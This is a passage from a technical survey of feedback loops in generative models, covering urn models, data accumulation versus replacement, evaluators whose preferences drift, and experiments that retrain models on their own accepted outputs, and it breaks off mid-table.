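This doesn't depend on $k$. Once the urn holds 100 balls, it is as likely to contain 1 red ball as 50 or 99. The red share settles in the long run, but its final value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Two identical shops with identical editors can therefore end up with very different mixtures of styles, purely because their first few descriptions differed.

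Pemantle (2007), in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*, notes that economists call this lock-in. In the urn, however, lock-in means that the mixture settles while both colours keep appearing. Once the urn holds a thousand balls, adding another changes the red share by less than 0.1 percentage points.

A larger starting archive reduces the role of chance. With ten balls of each colour at the start, about 95% of urns end up between 29% and 71% red.

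The following table compares archives that start with ten items. In each round, the software draws all copies from the archive as it stood at the start of the round. The reference items come from a source with the same mixture as the original archive. The figures are the average share of the initial $H$ that remains.

| In each round | After 10 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Ten copies replace all ten items | 35% | 0% |
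| Five copies replace five random items | 44% | 0% |
| Nine copies and one reference item replace all ten | 66% | 64% |
| Ten copies join the archive and nothing leaves | 95% | 94% |

Chance reduces variety within each archive but creates differences between archives, so a style lost from one shop may survive in another. This protection weakens when systems learn from one another. In *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026) analyse networks of models that train on real data and on each other's outputs. They derive an upper limit on how different the models can remain and show that training on each other's outputs makes them more alike. Their result describes average behaviour in a network and does not address the effects of chance.

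The urn, too, is an analogy for most archives. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017) had already applied it to a different kind of learning system. A more direct result exists for a generator that retrains after every new output.

### When the leader gets more than its share

In the Pólya urn, a colour's chance of being drawn equals its share of the balls. If the chance is instead proportional to the square of the colour's count, then with three red balls and two black, the chance of red is 9/(9 + 4), or 69%, rather than 60%. If red is drawn, the counts become four and two, and the next chance of red is 80%.

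This small change removes the stable mixtures. Starting from three red and two black, there is a 23% chance that black is never drawn again. With probability 1, all draws are eventually the same colour, and that colour is red in about 80% of cases. Unlike in reward-driven selection, neither colour is better, and the advantage goes to whichever is ahead.

Marchi, Soatto and colleagues (2024), in *Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning*, prove a version of this for generative models. Their model starts with an outside dataset, generates an output, adds it to the data and retrains. The deciding factor is the sampling temperature $T$, a setting that makes outputs more or less predictable. It changes each output's probability $\theta_i$ to

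$$\frac{\theta_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j \theta_j^{1/T}}.$$

Sampling at temperature 1 does not alter the model's probabilities, and if the model fits its data perfectly, the loop is a Pólya urn. Marchi and colleagues prove that the model's probabilities then move only a limited distance from their starting values, and less when the initial dataset is larger. This also holds for an imperfect fit if the training errors average out.

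A temperature of 0.5 gives the squared weights. With a nearly perfect fit, a single output comes to dominate from almost any starting point at any temperature below 1. Above 1, some outputs may disappear and the rest become equally likely, so the loop still loses information about their frequencies in the original data. A limited amount of outside data doesn't prevent either result.

Such a takeover can be very slow, as with selection in a growing archive. With squared weights and a large archive, a kind with a 60% share reaches 90% only after the archive has grown about elevenfold, and 99% after it has grown about elevenfold again.

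Retrieval could also give the leading style more than its share. If the software always picks the descriptions most typical of the archive, a style with 60% of the items may fill all five places in the prompt. A model may also cite its own text more often than that text's share of the references would explain, as experiments with retrieval have found. Marchi and colleagues' proof concerns retraining, so it doesn't cover these cases.

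### Replacing or accumulating data

The contrast between replacement and growth also appears in research on model collapse. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that many early results depended on discarding the old data in every round. They use linear regression to compare discarding old data with keeping it, where each model learns from noisy answers generated by its predecessors.

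If each new dataset replaces the last, every round adds the same amount of error. After ten rounds, the expected squared error is ten times that of the first model. If the data accumulate, the batch from round $i$ makes up only $1/i$ of the training set. Its noise therefore adds only $1/i^2$ to the squared error, and the total stays below

$$1+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{9}+\cdots=\frac{\pi^2}{6}\approx 1.64$$

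times the first model's error. A sum of the same kind limits how far the shares in a Pólya urn can move.

A larger dataset alone isn't enough to keep the error bounded. If the operator discards the old data but generates twice as much in round two, three times as much in round three and so on, the error still grows without limit, but only logarithmically, reaching about 2.9 times the first model's error after ten rounds. The deciding assumption is that the original data stay in the training set.

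Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained small language models on children's stories. Replacement increased test error, while accumulation kept it level or reduced it. Older language models had written the stories, so "real" data here only means data from outside the loop.

Their image experiment, which trained a generator on photographs of faces, is less reassuring. Even with accumulation, the generator's error rose slowly and its variety fell. The generated faces still differed in major features such as gender, but no longer seemed to include details such as glasses. Rare features can be lost even when average error is limited.

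Later work qualifies the result further. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites evidence that accumulation produces a worse final model than training on real data alone. In simulations for *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026), a model estimated category frequencies from a growing dataset, with only synthetic data added each round. Its error always levelled off above the starting value, though larger batches reduced the gap. With a constant or slowly falling share of real data, the model could recover the true frequencies.

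Many archives fall between full replacement and full accumulation. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) tests a case where each generation trains on a fixed number of items drawn at random from the original data and all earlier outputs. The model got worse at first but soon stabilised. An archive that keeps only the last few rounds protects less against this decline, because the original data eventually drop out.

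Gerstgrasser and colleagues' language models did well with accumulation even at a temperature of 0.3, where Marchi and colleagues predict that one output will take over. The two results are compatible because the experiments measured test error over a few rounds, while the theorem describes the limit, which is approached very slowly under accumulation.

### Loops that forget their starting point

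In the urn, the first few draws affect the mixture forever, but in some loops the starting point eventually stops mattering. *A Markovian View of Iterative-Feedback Loops in Image Generative Models* (Vats, Crandall and Goree, 2026) models repeated image generation as a Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the current one. If the chain is ergodic, it reaches the same long-run distribution from any start. If the images' internal features also shrink toward a few directions, the loop settles into a narrow set of outputs, which the paper calls neural resonance.

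They tested this with image generators that retrained on their own output, and with one that had fixed weights and received only features of its latest images as input. The second set-up is closer to retrieval. The retrained generators produced repetitive but recognisable images of handwritten digits. With a more varied set of photographs, most recognisable objects disappeared within five rounds. By contrast, a system that repeatedly converted images of horses to zebras and back settled into several different patterns.

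The experiments are better evidence for resonance than for ergodicity. When the distance between generations levels off, Vats and colleagues take this as a sign that the loop has reached its long-run distribution. But a Pólya urn also levels off, at a different mixture in each run. One of the loops they class as ergodic was still changing after 100 generations.

The outcome depends on whether lost styles can return and whether old items keep their weight. The Markov property doesn't determine it, because the Wright–Fisher model has that property too. When the software replaces the whole archive with copies, a lost style stays lost and chance determines which style survives. If reference data keep reintroducing every style into the same archive, the effect of its starting mixture gradually fades. If the archive keeps everything and only adds copies, its early history continues to affect the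 mixture.

Early imbalances in a loop may persist in practice even when theory guarantees that they eventually fade. Pemantle describes Friedman's urn, in which each draw adds balls of both colours. The colours' shares always approach one half, even if each draw adds 1,000 balls of the drawn colour and only one of the other. But that urn would have to grow by a factor of about $2^{500}$ to halve an imbalance. If each draw instead adds nine balls of the drawn colour and one of the other, the urn has to grow only 32-fold.

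A single run that levels off is compatible with all of these explanations, but an operator can tell some of them apart by running several copies of the loop. If copies with the same start end up with different winners or mixtures, chance has played a large part. If they agree, the operator can try different starts. If those runs also agree, this suggests a fixed preference or an ergodic loop.

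## Theory of evaluators whose preferences follow the outputs

The models so far assume that the evaluator's preferences are fixed, but an editor who reads the assistant's descriptions every day may come to like whatever the assistant tends to write. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) adds this effect to the fixed-preference model of Ferbach and colleagues. In the extended model, accepted outputs change the generator, whose new outputs then change the evaluator's preferences.

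### Two linked updates

Each output $x$ has a unit feature vector $\varphi(x)$, whose entries measure qualities such as plainness or vividness. The evaluator's preferences in round $t$ form a vector $w_t$ with one entry per quality and a norm of at most 1. The reward of an output is $r_t(x) = \langle w_t, \varphi(x)\rangle$, the sum of the products of matching entries, and it lies between −1 and 1.

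As before, the evaluator picks one of $K$ candidates, now with a probability proportional to $e^{\tau r_t(x)}$. The new symbol $\tau$ is the sharpness of choice. At $\tau = 1$ the rule is the same as before, while at $\tau = 5$ a candidate whose reward is 0.5 higher than its only rival's wins 92% of the time instead of 62%. Retraining then gives

$$p_{t+1}(x) = (1-\eta)\,p_{\text{ref}}(x) + \eta\,p_t(x)\,H_t(x).$$

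Here $\eta$ is the share of accepted outputs in the training set, and $p_t$ and $p_{\text{ref}}$ are defined as before. $H_t(x)$ is the factor by which selection multiplies the probability of $x$, as in the fixed-preference model but with $\tau r_t$ in place of $r$.

The preferences then move toward the new outputs:

$$w_{t+1} = (1-\beta)\,w_t + \beta\,\bar\varphi(p_{t+1}).$$

$\bar\varphi(p_{t+1})$ is the average feature vector of the new generator's outputs, and $\beta$ is the fraction of the distance to that average that the preferences move in one round.

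### The same shop with two possible outcomes

Suppose the shop's assistant writes only two types of description, plain with features (1, 0) and vivid with features (0, 1), and trains only on accepted outputs, so $\eta = 1$. Let $\tau = 1$, $\beta = 0.1$ and the number of candidates be large. Runs A and B both start with 40% vivid descriptions. The editor's starting preferences are (0.475, 0.525) in run A, a lead of 0.05 for vivid, and (0.4, 0.6) in run B, a lead of 0.20.

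| Round | A: vivid share | A: lead for vivid | A: average reward | B: vivid share | B: lead for vivid | B: average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.41 | −0.04 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 0.33 | −0.13 | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| 20 | 0.02 | −0.54 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Limit | 0 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In run A, the vivid share rises to 42%, but most of what the editor reads is still plain. By the third round the editor prefers plain descriptions, and the vivid ones disappear. In run B, the initial preference lasts long enough for vivid descriptions to become the majority, after which reading them strengthens the preference. The threshold between these two outcomes is an initial lead of about 0.10.

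The system has a third equilibrium, with equal shares and an indifferent editor, but it is unstable. With these settings, a small imbalance eventually grows by about 20% per round.

### The condition for lock-in

As with fixed preferences, selection without reference data leaves a mix of outputs unchanged only if they all have the same reward. A generator that always produces the same output meets this condition, and if the preferences match that output's features, they don't change either. Each possible output therefore has an equilibrium in which the generator produces only that output, whatever its quality.

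Wei and colleagues' lock-in theorem describes starting points from which one particular output is certain to win. Let $\gamma$ be the smallest lead in reward that this output has over any rival when the preferences match its features exactly. In the shop, $\gamma = 1$. The theorem requires a head start in both the preferences and the generator:

- The preferences must be within a distance of $\gamma/4$ of the output's features. The output's lead in reward is then at least $\gamma/2$, so selection reduces the share of every rival relative to it. With many candidates, this ratio falls in each round to at most $e^{-\tau\gamma/2}$ of its previous value, or 61% in the shop.
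- The rivals' combined share must be below $\gamma/8$, below one half, and below the proportion by which selection is certain to cut that ratio in one round. The average features of the outputs are then so close to the leader's that they can't pull the preferences out of the permitted range.

Both conditions therefore hold in every later round. In the shop, vivid descriptions are certain to win only if they make up more than 87.5% of the outputs at the start. If the editor chooses between only two drafts, that threshold rises to about 95%.

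The theorem proves that a near-monopoly sustains itself, but not that every small early lead wins. In run A, an output with a small lead in preferences loses. Run B, however, shows that lock-in can also begin far outside the range the theorem covers. The theorem excludes outputs with identical features because the evaluator can't distinguish them and any mixture of them is an equilibrium.

### Why approval rises in both cases

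At either end, the average reward is 1, the highest possible value. An editor surrounded by plain descriptions is as satisfied as one surrounded by vivid ones, so the editor's satisfaction can't be used to judge which outcome is better.

Approval can rise while the outputs get worse by the editor's original standard. In run A, the average reward rises from 0.495 to 1, but under the editor's initial preferences the final descriptions would score 0.475, less than the original mix.

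Once the preferences have caught up with the outputs, $w$ equals $\bar\varphi(p)$. If different kinds of output have no features in common, the average reward is then $\sum_x p(x)^2$, the probability that two randomly drawn outputs are of the same kind. Approval in the model therefore measures only how uniform the outputs are. Ten equally common kinds give a reward of 0.1, and a single kind gives 1.

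Research on performative prediction studies a similar problem, in which predictive models change the data they later learn from. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) introduced the term in *Performative Prediction*. For example, a video service that predicts a visitor will like a video may display it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. A model is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that its own deployment produces. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, compare this kind of stability to an echo chamber. The data from a stable model's deployment give no reason to replace it, although a different model might do better once deployed.

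Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways for a model to reduce its error. It can fit current conditions better, which they call learning, or it can change the conditions in its own favour, which they call steering. The same distinction applies to the shop's rise in approval:

| | Total gain in reward | Gain by the original preferences | Gain from changed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 0.505 | −0.020 | 0.525 |
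| Run B | 0.520 | 0.120 | 0.400 |

An operator who knows only that users approve more sees just the first column, which is almost the same in both runs. The operator could see the second column by using a frozen evaluator that keeps the original preferences.

In the basic version of performative prediction, deploying the same model always produces the same data. In Wei and colleagues' model, the evaluator's preferences can differ even when the generator is the same, depending on what the evaluator saw earlier. Their model therefore belongs with later extensions of performative prediction in which the population has its own state.

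### How much reference data makes the starting point irrelevant

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if the data respond weakly enough to the model and the loss function is well behaved enough. Under these conditions, each round shrinks the gap between any two runs, as in the proof by Zhao and colleagues. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) shows that reusing datasets from earlier rounds makes retraining converge on a wider class of problems.

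Wei and colleagues use the same shrinking argument for the generator and the preferences together. They show that the system has a single equilibrium, which it reaches from any start, if

$$\eta\,(L_p+2L_w)<1, \qquad L_p = 2e^{2\tau}(2+e^{2\tau}), \qquad L_w = 2\tau e^{4\tau}.$$

The constant $L_p$ is an upper bound on how much one round of selection can magnify a difference between two generators. $L_w$ is the corresponding bound on the effect of a difference in preferences.

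At $\tau = 1$, $L_p$ is about 139. If the preferences never changed, this constant would limit accepted outputs to 0.72% of the training data. Changing preferences add $2L_w$, or about 218, to the constant. This lowers the limit to 0.28%, so the guarantee requires more than 99.7% reference data. At $\tau = 5$, the sharpness used in the main experiments, the guarantee permits fewer than one accepted output in ten billion training examples.

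These limits are far stricter than necessary. The condition guarantees a single equilibrium, but a system that violates it may also have one. The steps of the proof support constants half as large, but this raises the limit at $\tau = 1$ only to 0.56%. For fixed preferences and two candidates, Zhao and colleagues require just over half the data to be reference data, while the condition based on $L_p$ requires more than 99% at the same sharpness.

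The shop with two kinds of description allows an exact comparison. Suppose half the reference data are plain and half vivid, and the editor chooses among many candidates. Near the balanced mix, once the preferences have caught up, each round multiplies a small imbalance by $\eta(1+\tau/2)$. Solving both updates for their fixed points shows that the balanced mix is the only equilibrium exactly when

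$$\eta \le \frac{2}{2+\tau}.$$

At $\tau = 1$, accepted outputs can make up two thirds of the training data, about 240 times the theorem's bound. At $\tau = 5$, the limit is 29%. The speed $\beta$ at which preferences change doesn't affect these limits.

With less reference data than this, the starting point still affects which style dominates. At $\tau = 1$ with 20% reference data, for example, the shop ends with either 81% vivid or 81% plain descriptions.

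### Experiments with simulated preferences

Wei and colleagues tested the model on the CIFAR-10 photographs. In each round, an image generator produced 10,000 images and simulated users selected 5,000. The researchers then fine-tuned the generator on a training set of 5,000 that mixed these selections with real photographs. A classifier supplied the features, which were essentially its estimated probabilities for the ten classes. The main runs lasted 20 rounds with $\tau = 5$ and $\beta = 0.01$.

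Without real photographs, initial preferences for aeroplanes raised their share of the outputs from about 10% to more than 95%, while every other class fell below 5%. Initial preferences for cats made cats dominant. When 90% of each training set consisted of real photographs, evenly divided among the classes, the outputs stayed close to balanced whether the initial preferences were for aeroplanes or cats. The share of accepted outputs in those training sets was about a billion times what the theorem allows at this sharpness.

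However, they are only weak evidence for a single equilibrium. At $\beta = 0.01$, the preferences keep about 82% of their initial direction after 20 rounds, so users who started out preferring aeroplanes still wanted very different things from those who started out preferring cats. The outputs were also almost guaranteed to be balanced, whatever the users preferred. If the generator reproduces its training data, and 90% of that data is balanced photographs, every class stays between 9% and 19%.

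With 50% real photographs, the aeroplane share levelled off at about 50%. For this setting, the equations have a balanced equilibrium and at least ten others, each with about 50% of the outputs in one class. At this sharpness, the starting point would therefore still affect the outcome even when half the data are real photographs.

Because preferences changed slowly, the runs without real data mostly show selection under nearly constant preferences. Faster adaptation ($\beta = 0.3$) slowed the takeover because the generator began with all ten classes, so the users' preferences first moved toward a balanced mix and only later back toward aeroplanes.

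The trained generator also changed less than the equations predict. At $\tau = 1$, exact retraining would make over 90% of the outputs aeroplanes after five rounds, but the classes stayed close to balanced. A second type of image generator reached only 58% to 59% aeroplanes after ten rounds in three repetitions, and its images became blurry.

For text, Wei and colleagues used GPT-2, a small language model, and AG News, a collection of news items in four categories. When simulated users initially preferred sports and training included no real texts, sports made up more than 90% of the outputs by round ten. When users initially preferred science and technology, that category became dominant. Including real texts in training limited the dominance in both cases, but the categories' shares fluctuated, and the model didn't reproduce a balanced mix even when it trained only on balanced real texts.

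The researchers also tested a way to protect particular categories. If a category makes up 24.3% of the reference data, and reference data make up 33% of the training set, then it makes up at least 8% of the training set even if users never select it. The method searches for the cheapest reference data that guarantee every protected category a minimum share. This guarantee depends on the generator reproducing its training mix, but not on the strict condition for a single equilibrium.

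In the image experiment, the goal was a share of at least 8% each for frogs, horses, ships and trucks. With the designed reference data, which made up about a third of the training set, their shares were 8.4% to 11.3% after 20 rounds. With 50% evenly divided reference data, they were only 5.9% to 7.7%, at a slightly lower cost. In the text experiment, world news reached 14.0%, short of its 15% target, even though the researchers had adjusted the calculation for GPT-2's imperfect learning and used 90% reference data.

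### Boredom, disagreement and other omissions

The preference update always moves toward the outputs, so it can't represent users who tire of repetition. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) notes that chatbot users' preferences may drift toward a model's existing tendencies, but that users may also stop liking a trait once it becomes extreme.

The main result could reverse if the shop's editor got bored with whichever style was common. If the editor's taste moved away from the prevailing style as fast as it moves toward it in the example, the shares of plain and vivid descriptions near the balanced mix would go back and forth in smaller and smaller swings and return to 50% each. Whether taste follows or avoids what is common therefore matters more than exactly how fast it changes.

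Wei and colleagues discuss other response rules, including one that weakens when outputs differ greatly from current preferences. But under all of them, any single output remains an equilibrium because preferences stop changing once they match the outputs, whereas a bored user's preferences would keep changing.

The model also gives the whole population one preference vector, although Falahati and colleagues showed that fixed, conflicting preferences can maintain variety. Wei and colleagues write equations for several groups that all learn from the same outputs, but leave open whether the groups' preferences would converge. If those preferences all move toward the same average output, the disagreement that maintains variety may fade.

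Each output has a single reward at any moment, so the evaluator can't on average prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) analyses a different form of repeated preference training that allows such cycles. When updates are aggressive and the training data come mostly from the current model, cyclic preferences can make the process oscillate without settling, and strongly consistent preferences can drive it to an extreme.

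## Experiments that retrain a model on its accepted outputs

Many experiments on this kind of loop use maths or programming problems because a program can check the answers. One round typically has four steps:

1. A language model writes one or more solutions to each training problem.
2. A program compares each final answer with an answer key or, for code, runs it against tests.
3. The researchers fine-tune a model on the solutions that pass.
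4. The new model writes the solutions for the next round.

The answer key comes from outside the loop, so checking solutions against it adds information even though the model writes all of them. However, the check covers only the final answer, so a solution with faulty reasoning and a correct answer still enters the archive.

### STaR and ReST-EM

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) ran an early version of this loop with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. The model wrote reasoning and an answer for each problem, and the researchers added the reasoning to the training set only if the answer was right. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, reached 68.8%, compared with 36.6% for the original model with worked examples in its prompt and 60.0% for a copy fine-tuned to answer without reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, accuracy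 rose from 3.1% to 10.1%.

The gains end when the model stops solving new training problems, because a failed problem adds nothing to the training set. To get further, Zelikman and colleagues showed the model the right answer to each failed problem, had it write reasoning that led to that answer, and trained it on this reasoning as if it had been written without the hint. This raised accuracy to 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, but only to 10.7% on GSM8K.

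A weakness of the method is that it accepts lucky guesses. Suppose a model can work out 40% of the questions on a multiple-choice test with five options per question, and guesses the rest. A fifth of the guesses are right, so 52% of its answers are accepted, and 23% of those are guesses. Zelikman and colleagues found that sampling at a higher temperature made right answers with wrong reasoning more common and produced worse models.

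Accepted errors can do more harm as the archive grows. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) describes an experiment with ten models that had learned to add numbers of up to ten digits. Each model answered between 10,000 and 1 million 11-digit sums, and the researchers then trained it on its original data plus all these answers, right or wrong. The models that were poor at 11-digit sums got worse as the number of different answers grew, although the share of errors stayed about the same and the total amount of training on such sums was constant. A wide variety of errors seems to do more harm than a few errors repeated often. The better models showed no clear pattern.

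In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) ran a larger version of the loop, called ReST-EM, with Google's PaLM 2 models. The models wrote 32 solutions to each problem in MATH, a collection of competition problems, and 64 programs for each task in APPS, a set of coding exercises. On MATH, test accuracy rose by 5.9 percentage points for a smaller model and 6.3 for a larger one. The gains on APPS were similar.

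Most of the improvement came in the first round. On MATH, the larger model scored 41% after two rounds and 41.9% after three, while accuracy on APPS fell in the second round. Accuracy on the training problems kept rising, so Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, especially on APPS, which has about a third as many training problems as MATH. On MATH, repeating the loop still worked better than drawing three times as many solutions in a single round, which reached 40.3%.

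### Accuracy on one attempt and coverage over many

A model's accuracy on single attempts can rise while the model gets worse in ways this doesn't measure. Wu, Li and Liu (2024), in *Progress or Regress?*, trained three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on maths, coding and everyday knowledge. They sampled 50 answers per problem and checked them against the known answers. In some runs, they fine-tuned the models on only the correct answers. In others, they used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer, or alternated between the two methods.

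Single-attempt accuracy improved for every combination of model, task and method, but it usually levelled off or fell slightly after four or five rounds. Mistral-7B solved 72.8% of the GSM8K problems at its best, up from 61.8% after initial fine-tuning on the supplied solutions. On a set of short programming tasks, LLaMA3-8B improved only from 44.2% to 46.4%.

As accuracy rose, Mistral-7B's solutions became less varied in their wording, meaning and equations. Wu and colleagues call such hidden declines self-improvement reversal. Some of the decline among correct solutions could be an artefact of their growing number, because a larger set tends to repeat more of its equations. But variety also fell among the incorrect solutions, whose number presumably shrank.

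Wu and colleagues also looked at the test problems that the first version of Mistral-7B failed but later versions solved. With up to 64 attempts, the first version solved nearly all of them too. The researchers conclude that the loop mainly taught the model to choose better among answers it could already produce. The result is weak evidence for this on CommonsenseQA, since 64 random guesses among five options would almost certainly include the right one. The maths problems are a better test because their answers are free-form.

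The narrowing may also affect new kinds of problems. When Wu and colleagues trained on GSM8K and tested on harder algebra, accuracy fell with both methods that included fine-tuning on correct answers. It rose with DPO alone, but mostly on the easier problems.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured coverage directly. They repeatedly retrained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen-1.5 model on its own answers to GSM8K problems, keeping only the answers that the model itself judged correct. Over successive rounds, pass@k rose when *k* was small and fell when *k* was large. They suggest that the model rejected some correct but rare answers, and so settled on wrong answers to some questions.

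An example with two questions shows how this can happen. At the start, the model answers question A correctly 60% of the time and question B 5% of the time. On A, it accepts 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. On B, it is more easily fooled, and accepts 60% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones. If each new model exactly reproduces the accepted answers to each question, three rounds have this effect:

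| | Right on A | Right on B | Average accuracy | Average pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 5% | 33% | 98% |
| After 3 rounds | 92% | 2% | 47% | 88% |

Average accuracy rises because the improvement on A outweighs the decline on B. Coverage falls because the model already solved A within 64 attempts almost every time, so the improvement on A adds almost nothing to offset the decline on B.

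Song and colleagues use the generation-verification gap, the accuracy of accepted answers minus the accuracy of all answers, to predict how much a model can still gain. In the example, the gap falls from 6.9 percentage points to 1.6 in three rounds, even though the evaluator hasn't changed. In their experiments with models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for all sizes. Some of the first-round gain in accuracy was superficial, because fine-tuning had taught the smaller models to put their answers in the required format.

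Retraining can improve both accuracy and coverage. After Singh and colleagues retrained their larger model with ReST-EM, it had higher coverage than the original model at every value of *k* they tested, although the gain was usually largest for a single attempt. They checked outputs with answer keys and tests, which may explain why their result differs from Song and colleagues' result. But the two experiments also used different models and training problems, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the evaluator.

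In theory, retraining a model on outputs that pass an exact check can't reduce its coverage of the training problems. If the model solves a problem at least occasionally and the retrained model perfectly reproduces those correct solutions, it will solve the problem every time. Coverage can fall only for reasons this ideal case leaves out: the evaluator may make mistakes, the sample may contain no correct solution, or training on one problem may change the answers to another.

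The same reasoning applies to reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, which also rewards correct answers but draws new answers and updates the model many times during training instead of in a few large rounds. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the previous model. The ideal update then multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.5$, the success rate on a problem that the model solved 1% of the time rises to 6.9%.

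This objective therefore favours no correct solution over another, so any loss of coverage would have to come from imperfect sampling and training. The DPO runs by Wu and colleagues show that variety can fall when training uses both correct and incorrect answers, but they do not show how much coverage reinforcement learning itself loses.

### How a correctness check can lose alternative solutions

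An exact check accepts every correct solution, whatever its method, so under the formula for repeated selection, correct methods should keep their relative proportions. Real loops, however, use small samples, which can miss rare methods. If 2% of a model's correct solutions to a problem use an unusual method, there is an 82% chance that none of ten accepted solutions will use it. The training set is still correct, but it gives the next model no example of that method for that problem. STaR kept at most one solution per problem in each round, so a round's training set could not include alternative solutions to the same problem.

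Sampling at a temperature below 1 can also make the common method more common. ReST-EM used a temperature of 0.7, and Wu and colleagues used 0.75. Suppose two equally correct methods have probabilities of 80% and 20% under the model, and the first word of the answer determines which method it uses. At a temperature of 0.7, the model writes the common method 88% of the time. If each new model reproduces the distribution of the last one's outputs, the common method reaches 98% after three rounds, even though the check accepts both methods equally.

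Hard problems also get less weight in the training data. In 32 attempts at each problem, a model that solves one 90% of the time and another 5% of the time produces on average about 29 correct solutions to the first and 1.6 to the second. It has a 19% chance of producing none for the second. Singh and colleagues limited this imbalance by including at most ten solutions per problem, which in this example reduces the ratio from 18:1 to about 6:1.

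### Replayed random numbers

A loop can also lose variety because of how its software draws random numbers. In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) trained eight open models with 1 to 4 billion parameters on their own continuations of Wikipedia text. In each generation, a model continued 4,200 prompts, a quality filter kept 2,100 of the continuations, and a fresh copy of the original model trained on them. Only text passed from one generation to the next.

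A language model chooses each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random, using numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. The same seed always gives the same numbers. In vLLM, the software Liu and Han used to run the models, setting one seed for a batch gives every prompt the same random numbers at the same position in its text. Reusing the seed repeats these numbers in the next generation.

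For every token in its vocabulary, vLLM draws a random number and picks the token with the highest ratio of probability to random number. A token with a very small number can therefore win despite a modest probability. If its probability is $p$ and its number is $x$, it wins with probability

$$w = e^{-x(1-p)/p},$$

averaged over the numbers of the other tokens. With $p = 0.05$ and $x = 0.01$, this is 83%. In separate draws, such an $x$ would be rare and the token would win 5% of the time overall. When all prompts share the draw, the token can appear at the same position in most of the texts. Training on those texts raises $p$, and the same draw then makes the token win even more often.

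Liu and Han tested sharing and replay separately. The table shows the fraction of four-word sequences that are unique, before training and after three generations:

| Random numbers | StableLM-2-1.6B | StableLM-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Same for all prompts, replayed every generation | 0.981 → 0.152 | 0.983 → 0.051 |
| Same for all prompts, new every generation | 0.981 → 0.955 | 0.983 → 0.981 |
| Different for each prompt, replayed every generation | 0.999 → 0.998 | 0.999 → 0.999 |
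| Different for each prompt, new every generation | 0.999 → 0.999 | 0.999 → 1.000 |

The fast loss occurred only when the prompts shared random numbers and those same numbers recurred. When both conditions held, seven of the eight models fell to between 0.045 and 0.38 after three generations. When each prompt had its own new seed, those seven stayed at or above 0.98.

Sampling drift is far too slow to explain such a loss. With 2,100 texts, the copying formula for finite archives predicts that variety would take more than 1,400 rounds to halve. That formula assumes independent draws, but draws that share a seed aren't independent. A filter that checks each text separately can't detect the problem, because a phrase may look acceptable in one text and still appear in all the others.

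Some of the loop's effect also remains in the model's weights. When Liu and Han gave each prompt its own seed after three generations of replay, StableLM-2-1.6B recovered to 0.82, but a phrase that had appeared in all its texts still appeared in 46% of them. Changing the shared seed every generation only partly fixes the problem. In two of three longer runs with this setting, a single phrase appeared in 15% and 30% of the texts, respectively, by the eighth generation.

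Diversity scores can also miss a serious decline. Three models became incoherent within three generations, even with separate seeds. By then, 93% of the texts from one of them, Granite-3.3-2B, contained long runs of symbols, yet nearly all its four-word sequences were unique. Perplexity, which measures how poorly another language model predicts a text, did reveal the decline.

Most of these results come from one run per setting, and the fast loss did not occur in the two models tested at a temperature of 0.7. Still, the results are a reason to check the seeds before blaming a sudden collapse on training itself. Liu and Han found the same seeding pattern in a published experiment by Kazdan and colleagues. In one round of its released data, three quarters of the rows were texts that each occurred 54 to 60 times. Liu and Han did not establish how much the pattern affected that experiment's conclusions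 or look for it in other work.

### One dominant supplier of text

A model may also learn mostly from another model's outputs. In *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It*, Liu and Han (2026) had eight open models with 1 to 3 billion parameters contribute to a shared pool of 2,100 texts. In each of five generations, fresh copies of all eight trained on the whole pool. In the baseline, each model wrote one eighth of the pool. In other runs, Phi-2, whose initial texts differed most from the other models' texts, wrote 28%, 50% or 90%.

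The models drifted in the same direction. In the baseline, common function words such as "the" and "of" fell from 211 to 78 per thousand words, but the texts did not become repetitive. This direction was largely due to the sampling settings, which penalised words that had already appeared in a text. Without these penalties, function words started at 302 per thousand and became more frequent, and the texts became repetitive.

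Liu and Han used embeddings to separate the speed of a model's change from its direction. They averaged the embeddings of each model's texts, and the averages from the baseline run formed a route from one generation to the next. For each model in another run, they found the nearest point on that route. If that point belongs to an earlier generation than the model's own, the model has changed more slowly than the baseline. The distance between the model and that point measures how far the model has departed from the route.

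The table shows how far the models were behind the baseline after five generations, compared with a second run of the baseline:

| Contents of the pool | Delay in generations |
|---|---|
| 28% from Phi-2 | 0.1 and 0.7 |
| 50% from Phi-2 | 0.8 and 1.3 |
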